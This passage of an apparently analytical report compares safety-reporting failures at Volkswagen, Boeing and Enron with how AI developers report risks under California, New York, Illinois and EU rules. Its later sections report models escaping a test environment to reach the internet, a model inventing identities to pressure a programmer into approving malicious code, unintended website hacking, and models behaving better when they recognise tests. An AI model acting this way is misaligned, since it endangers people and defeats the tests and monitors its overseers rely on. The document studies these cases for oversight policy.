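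Much of this resembles what happened at Boeing. Engineers there raised the right questions about MCAS but settled them among themselves, and the FAA never heard about the discussion. But Boeing's engineers had only simulations and flight tests to reassure them, whereas NASA's had years of successful flights. Structural secrecy also doesn't explain why Mark Forkner stayed silent after he had seen MCAS activate at low speed.

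The use of Volkswagen's software also "appears to have become routine" after the disputes of 2006 and 2007, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. Here, though, the people who used it knew what it was for.

Enron showed both patterns. Its staff discussed the Raptors without apparent concern, but its finance team disguised a loan as an outside investment in Chewco. WorldCom's central fraud was less ambiguous, because its accountants started with a target and adjusted the accounts to meet it.

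These differences affect which remedies are likely to help. Heavier penalties may deter a company that is calculating whether to cheat, but they have little effect on engineers who sincerely believe their product is safe. Vaughan recommends changing the conditions in which people decide, because a new manager in the same position may make the same choice.

### Would honest companies look any different?

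All five cases are in the table because they ended badly. If the same conditions were just as common at companies that reported honestly, those conditions would explain very little about why reporting failed in these cases.

Many of these conditions were clearly common. Every carmaker in the United States was tested on the same published driving schedules, yet the third diesel in the West Virginia University study, built by one of those carmakers, stayed close to the NOx limit in city traffic. Every public company paid its own auditor, yet auditors later exposed fraud at only seven of Andersen's 353 large clients, although others were probably hiding it too. A predictable test or a dependent auditor creates an opportunity for false reports, but most companies with that opportunity may not use it. Five failures cannot show how much each condition raises the risk.

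Warning signs can also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. After the *Challenger* disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear relationship. NASA and its contractor already had the data, but nobody had drawn that chart. Vaughan argues that signals which later seemed unmistakable had looked weak, mixed or routine before the disaster.

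The same caution applies to the Boeing engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. The question stands out now because two aircraft later crashed for that reason. Congressional staff found it in a collection of about 600,000 pages, and nobody has counted how many equally worrying questions in those pages turned out to be harmless. Anyone who fills in a table like the one above also knows how each case ended, and may be too quick to mark a cause as "present".

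Hindsight distorts the Volkswagen case much less. Volkswagen's engineers described the software's purpose in writing years before the scandal, so nobody has to reinterpret an ambiguous warning.

### A self-reporting regime that usually works

Aviation is the best evidence that a regulator can rely heavily on companies and still get good results. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI in a similar way, counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That record ended with a collision over Washington in January 2025. The count leaves out the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes because the crashes happened abroad, though the FAA had approved the aircraft.

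Downer cites older figures that cover design more directly, from a government study of 163 major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Investigators had identified the cause of 120 and blamed the aircraft's design or systems for 15 of them (12.5%) and human error for 71.7%. These figures may understate the manufacturers' responsibility, since a confusing design can lead a pilot to make a mistake. For example, an investigator could have blamed the MAX crashes on pilots who did not react as Boeing had assumed.

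The same study estimated that company designees were already carrying out 90% to 95% of the FAA's regulatory activities by 1993. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the amount of delegation alone cannot explain why the MAX failed when so many earlier aircraft were safe.

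Aviation failures are hard to hide. Downer quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's remark that the victims of air crashes are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed". Government investigators examine the wreckage and can trace the accident to a particular part. By contrast, nobody can trace an individual illness to one Volkswagen's exhaust.

Crashes also hurt the manufacturer. Several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s gave the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 a bad reputation, which Downer thinks the statistics hardly justified. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few ordered its successor, and the company eventually merged with Boeing. But a diesel that polluted more than its certificate implied could be more attractive to buyers, and Enron's investors were happy with false profits until the share price fell.

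Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft every day and have to report serious incidents as well as crashes, so regulators can check a manufacturer's predictions against millions of real flights. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) argues that experts can know how reliable a jetliner is in a way they cannot for a nuclear reactor.

The European Union uses a different safeguard for many consumer products. Manufacturers put the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets safety rules. They must keep the test records and accept legal responsibility, and an accredited outside body must review the design of high-risk products. Authorities also spot-check products on sale and can order recalls. Brundage and colleagues consider this combination effective, but they give no accident or compliance figures, so this example is weaker evidence than aviation's safety record.

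Aviation's advantages are smallest when a design is new. Airlines had no experience of MCAS on the 737 before the MAX entered service in 2017, and the first crash came the following year.

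## What must AI developers report, and who checks it?

Three American states have passed laws that require the companies training the most capable AI models to report on those models' dangers. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's in stages from the same day. Under all three laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval, and only Illinois will require an outside audit. The European Union has separate rules.

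### Which companies and dangers do the state laws cover?

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

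New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*, 2026) uses essentially the same definitions as California's law, as does the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which became law in July 2026. Some guides still describe New York's earlier version. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) mentions a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, which the amended act does not contain.

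All three laws focus on catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
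- escaped the control of its developer or user

A model that harmed many users one at a time would probably fall outside this definition.

### What must developers publish or file?

A large frontier developer has four main reporting duties:

- **Framework:** It publishes a document describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review this at least once a year.
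- **Transparency report:** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It can include this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model.
- **Internal-use summary:** It sends a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
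- **Incident report:** It tells the agency about any "critical safety incident".

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but their transparency reports need only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses.

The internal-use summaries matter because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so the public may see only the general framework for a model that stays inside the company. California lets the developer choose a different schedule for the confidential summaries, but in New York the state must agree to it.

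The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. When a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

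### Who signs, and what counts as a false statement?

None of the three laws requires a named employee to sign the framework, the transparency report or the internal-use summary. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that names three contacts, but the main contact's job is to answer official inquiries, not to vouch for the reports. By contrast, carmakers' representatives sign a statement of compliance, and chief executives have personally certified company accounts since 2002.

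All three laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The laws make an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer must meet both conditions to use this exception. A developer that sincerely believed a safeguard worked but ignored test results showing otherwise could have acted in good faith and still broken the law. The word "misleading" could also cover a technically accurate description that gives a false impression, as Boeing's description of MCAS did.

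The AI laws do not specify whose good faith counts when the person writing a report is unaware of something a colleague knows. Volkswagen's signed statement, by contrast, covered what the whole group knew.

### How large are the penalties?

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
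| Agency that receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
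| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |

In all three states, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois sets no later date for its rules on incidents and false statements, so they appear to start in January 2027.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. The laws also prohibit smaller frontier developers from making false statements, but set no penalty for those that do.

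A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Volkswagen's federal penalties came to about $7,350 per car, so $1 million would have covered about 136 cars. A developer could commit several violations, but the laws do not specify how to count them. An earlier version of California's bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

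None of the three laws makes it a crime to file a false report, although other laws still apply. They also give the states no power like the EPA's to withhold a certificate, which helped force Volkswagen to confess. New York and Illinois can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement, but filing one requires no judgement of whether its models are safe.

### How do the European rules differ?

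The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. The act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including a description of how they intend it to behave.

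The act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can do so only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that makes an honest mistake should not be fined. Under the act's original timetable, the developers' duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026.

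### What happens without an agreed test?

A carmaker has to meet a numerical limit in a government-designed test, but the state AI laws contain no safety test or limit. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but it chooses those thresholds and how to measure a model against them.

Suppose one company considers a model dangerous if it helps novices complete a difficult laboratory task, and another considers it dangerous if it scores 80% on a virology exam. The same model might cross one threshold but not the other, and both companies could truthfully report that they had followed their frameworks.

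This flexibility is useful because a test written into law could soon be out of date. But a company that designs its own test knows even more about it than Volkswagen knew about the EPA's test.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague or modest promises. Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval, though they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

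The state laws also have no equivalent of the carmaker's list of auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs). No state law specifically requires an AI developer to report that a model behaves differently during testing.

SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify developers' claims. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither of them a specific power to test a model or order an audit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is closer to the text than the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, which describes the law as trusting developers to manage risks and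 disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report. At WorldCom, accountants who objected to false entries felt they had nowhere to complain. Illinois's law has similar protections, but New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

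### What will Illinois's auditors check?

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted reports, though the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the findings.

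The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. The audit does not directly assess whether that framework is good enough, so a developer with weak safeguards could pass. But the auditor must also check whether the developer has obeyed the rule against misleading statements, and taking that seriously would require comparing the developer's safety claims with its evidence.

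The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact trade secrets and security information. The audit provisions entitle even the state to only a redacted copy. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services, as Andersen did to Enron.

### Proposals for licensed private reviewers

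The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a review of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It would require an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's, for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private reviewer.

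This reviewer would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the level as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, but sets no numerical limit. Each reviewer would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and a new official in the Department of Commerce would decide whether these were adequate.

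The official would have to revoke the licence if the reviewer lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. A reviewer could keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The bill would also count the theft of a model or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But it would override state laws that impose their own auditing and incident-reporting duties, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, so it could displace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July 2026, and it went to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress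 does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

California's SB 813 would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits over harm if they accepted review by a state-accredited private organisation and met its standards. The bill failed in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has passed a more cautious version, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

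### Should developers choose and pay their reviewers?

Supporters of private review argue that governments understand AI systems less well than developers do and cannot update their rules fast enough. They say competing private reviewers could follow the technology more closely. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay these reviewers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so an insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money.

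The older cases support both concerns. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had few engineers, and an AI regulator could easily have the same problem. But the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors shows the risk of letting companies choose and pay their reviewers.

The threat of losing a federal licence would give reviewers some reason to be strict, but Andersen also had a lot to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. Catastrophes should be rare, so a lenient reviewer might keep its licence and clients for years before anyone could show it was wrong.

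The shortage of government experts is a good reason to use private reviewers, but not a reason to let developers choose their own. A state could assign a licensed reviewer to each developer and pay for the work from a fee on the industry. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so they could collect this fee the same way.

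## Do AI developers' reports show the same weaknesses?

If the causes of the failures at Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron also affect AI developers, their safety reports should fail in similar ways. The table gives a prediction for each cause and the evidence that would count against that prediction. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 was already public when the predictions were written, so these are weaker tests than forecasts made in advance.

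| Cause in the older cases | Prediction for AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow check that the company knew in advance | Models will behave better in safety tests than in real use | Similar behaviour in both |
| A classification the company chose | Developers will place themselves just below thresholds that bring extra duties, or reword the thresholds | A developer declares that it has met a threshold when it could have argued otherwise |
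| Signers who lacked key facts | Reports will leave out dangers that their writers did not know about | Later reviews find nothing important missing |
| Dependent reviewers | Reviewers whom developers let in will endorse what they see | Reviewers publish serious criticism |
| Commercial targets | Developers will release models before completing the assessments they promised | Releases wait for the assessments |
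| Managers who stopped objections | Staff who doubt a report will fail to change it, and some will leave | Objections change the report or appear in it |
| Misleading follow-up answers | Developers will answer specific questions with true but general statements | Direct answers with evidence |

### Did Anthropic understate how much AI sped up its research?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 that covered the period up to 15 July. One danger it considered was AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

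In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

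METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Volkswagen's managers knew that their cars broke the limit, whereas Anthropic's public statement matched what the company believed. Its best estimate was 1.97, which is below two, and it suspected that the true figure was lower. But the gap is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR estimated the speed-up for October 2026 at about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

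The uncertainty was therefore real, but Anthropic described it more fully in private than in public. The missing sentence would have changed how readers understood the claim, and it is hard to see how publishing it could have helped a competitor. This makes the omission similar to Boeing's accurate but reassuring description of MCAS, though nothing published so far shows that Anthropic intended to mislead.

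Including it might not have changed the company's decision. Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed AI was important in sustaining the faster pace.

### Anthropic's announcement in November

Anthropic changed its position within three months. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 26 October it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. According to Zinner, Anthropic at first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, then added on 2 November that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

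The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

The announcement counts against the prediction that developers will stay just below their thresholds. Anthropic based it on its own forecasts, so outsiders could hardly have forced the company to make it. But in August, when Anthropic's estimate was almost two, its policy already covered expected progress. The announcement also came five days after METR published its findings. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already concluded from those findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part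 in the assessment.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. One reason the news appeared in the prospectus may be that a company's directors sign that document and investors can sue if it is misleading, whereas nobody has to sign a safety report.

Anthropic's treatment of biological and chemical weapons fits the prediction better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported in August that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give such people significant help, which might well have met the old one.

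A company can have good reasons to improve a badly worded threshold, and Anthropic did so openly, with a section on the change in its *Risk Report* (2026). But in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way. He argues that they should make real sacrifices before doing so, because a threshold is meant to settle in advance what the company will do.

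### How independent are the outside reviewers?

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used its model, and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model. In an updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR dropped its objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

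For the autumn assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

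Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

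Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic also had a business reason to withhold it. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much would only have helped a rival.

Arthur Andersen never saw WorldCom's ledger. METR did see much of the evidence that mattered, but its readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence. Bot Mutiny lists other weak points in the arrangement, which METR itself disclosed:

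- Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.
- One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
- METR recognised that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

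The terms can also be stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions.

California's law did not require any of these reviews, and other developers besides Anthropic have allowed them. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

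The prediction that dependent reviewers will be lenient has mostly been wrong so far. But METR depends on developers for access rather than fees, and a developer with something serious to hide could refuse that access.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year by not following its own safety framework. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports, OpenAI published its framework in May. It promised to assess each new model for four dangers and to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each:

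- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave risk tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says this policy has no assessment for loss of control. Yet in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

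OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

That reply may be accurate, but it does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI might have assigned them internally and decided it did not have to publish them, or it might believe that its older ratings satisfy the framework. Either defence would depend on what the framework promises and on SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments when releasing a model. When Fortune published its article, the claim was only an allegation by a campaign group.

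If OpenAI did skip the assessments, the case would support the prediction that developers release models before doing the safety work they promised. It gives less support to the idea that OpenAI was trying to make its models look safe, because the company rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, its highest level of danger. Even if found liable for three violations, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

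The allegation also shows an advantage of published frameworks, since The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards without seeing anything confidential. Nobody outside Volkswagen could have checked the company's list of emission control devices this way.

### Do Google DeepMind's two accounts conflict?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

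Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two accounts are compatible if AI is contributing a lot but progress is not getting faster. Cotra points out that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so researchers may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains made since October.

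The statements would be harder to reconcile if he was explaining the same model's results, which the company had credited in October to computing power and investment. A company might also have reasons to play down self-improvement in a risk assessment and play it up in an interview about its products. The reported statements are too general to show whether that happened here. It would help settle this to have an estimate, for a named model and period, of how much slower the work would have been without AI.

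### Do objections reach the report?

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

Robinson was unusually well placed to judge how OpenAI produced its reports, so the resignation deserves more weight than a typical complaint from a former employee. But a broken culture does not show that a particular report was false. Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom and Sherron Watkins at Enron, by contrast, could point to specific entries and deals that others could check. OpenAI's answer is also too general to refute the criticism.

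Anthropic's published report did reflect some disagreement. The company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior people had argued on both sides.

That detail came from one of Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages, documents and code and asked to look for omissions in the draft. After 24 minutes, Claude judged the section largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one place. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about whether its models were aligned. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fix everything first,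 saying it would have needed more time.

Claude is about as dependent on Anthropic as a reviewer can be, and it pointed out this conflict of interest. Its review cannot replace an outside one, but without Claude's review, readers would not have known how important the hidden incident was. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some authority over the company, could have requested an external review of the report but did not.

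### Can a model pass a test without anyone designing it to cheat?

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness. If the model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the developer will get a misleading result.

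Cheating that an AI model learned in training would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's fraud, which left evidence in the cars' code and the engineers' emails. The developer might have no such code or emails, and could truthfully deny having designed the model to cheat.

Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the tests would be much less reliable if a model were dangerously misaligned. Such a model would have the most reason to behave well while being watched, so the tests might miss the misalignment they are meant to detect.

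The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its training data, so a model could have seen the test material in advance. This problem is closer to the one with the EPA's driving schedules, which were published, so carmakers could also see them before the test.

Tests can still reveal serious misbehaviour, although they may miss a model that is better at hiding it. OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 invented identities in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. If these models knew they were being tested, that did not stop them from misbehaving.

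The best check would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, as researchers compared Volkswagen's cars on rollers and on the road. This works only if the developer looks at the records. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

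### The safety gap that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's report of February 2026 is the clearest example so far of an AI safety report that was wrong, and Anthropic itself corrected it. The company uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to its models and gave feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

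A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the February report.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a model search every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger, but it changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It also warned that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar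 problems existed.

This supports the prediction that reports will omit dangers their writers don't know about. Requiring a signature would not have helped, because an honest executive could have signed the February report. Anthropic's disclosure of the gap is also evidence against expecting AI developers to behave like Volkswagen, which confessed only under pressure from regulators. The Next Web's account mentions no such pressure on Anthropic.

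Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He makes this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst. The company disclosed the gap after closing it and finding no serious harm, which is easier than admitting a danger that remains. The redacted incident also shows that Anthropic's openness has limits.

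### Where the comparison with older industries fails

Regulators can measure a car's emissions, but developers have no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. The table shows some figures for Anthropic that METR calculated or collected, as reported by Brinsa and Bot Mutiny.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
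| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores when METR included other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff members' informal estimates of their own productivity in October 2026 | About 12 times |

The estimate of 12 can be compatible with the estimates near two, because a small speed-up in overall progress can require a large speed-up in labour. Cotra argues that for overall progress to double, researchers would have to improve their methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Further improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate of the current speed-up in labour is ten. A developer could therefore truthfully report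 either a large or a small number, and an outsider would need to know exactly what it measured.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that estimates also change when analysts include unreleased models. He cites a figure from an earlier Anthropic system card that rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 with newer internal models. Someone using only public information could have reached a lower figure in good faith.

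AI models also change much faster than cars or aircraft. Anthropic's August report was a month out of date when it appeared, and within three months the company had declared its threshold met. An outdated safety document was a sign that something had gone wrong at Boeing, but AI developers can hardly avoid producing them, so the date a report covers matters as much as its conclusion.

No court or regulator appears to have found that an AI developer knowingly made a false safety statement. This is an important difference from Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron, but it is weak evidence that the reports are honest. California's law has been in force for less than a year, while the older deceptions took about two to nine years to come out. An unsigned false report would also not be a false certification in the sense that Volkswagen's was.

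Developers are also hard to compare on this evidence. Most of the examples concern Anthropic, largely because it has published the most about its own failures. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by any rival about its own safeguards. A developer that disclosed less would give critics less to find, even if its models were no safer.
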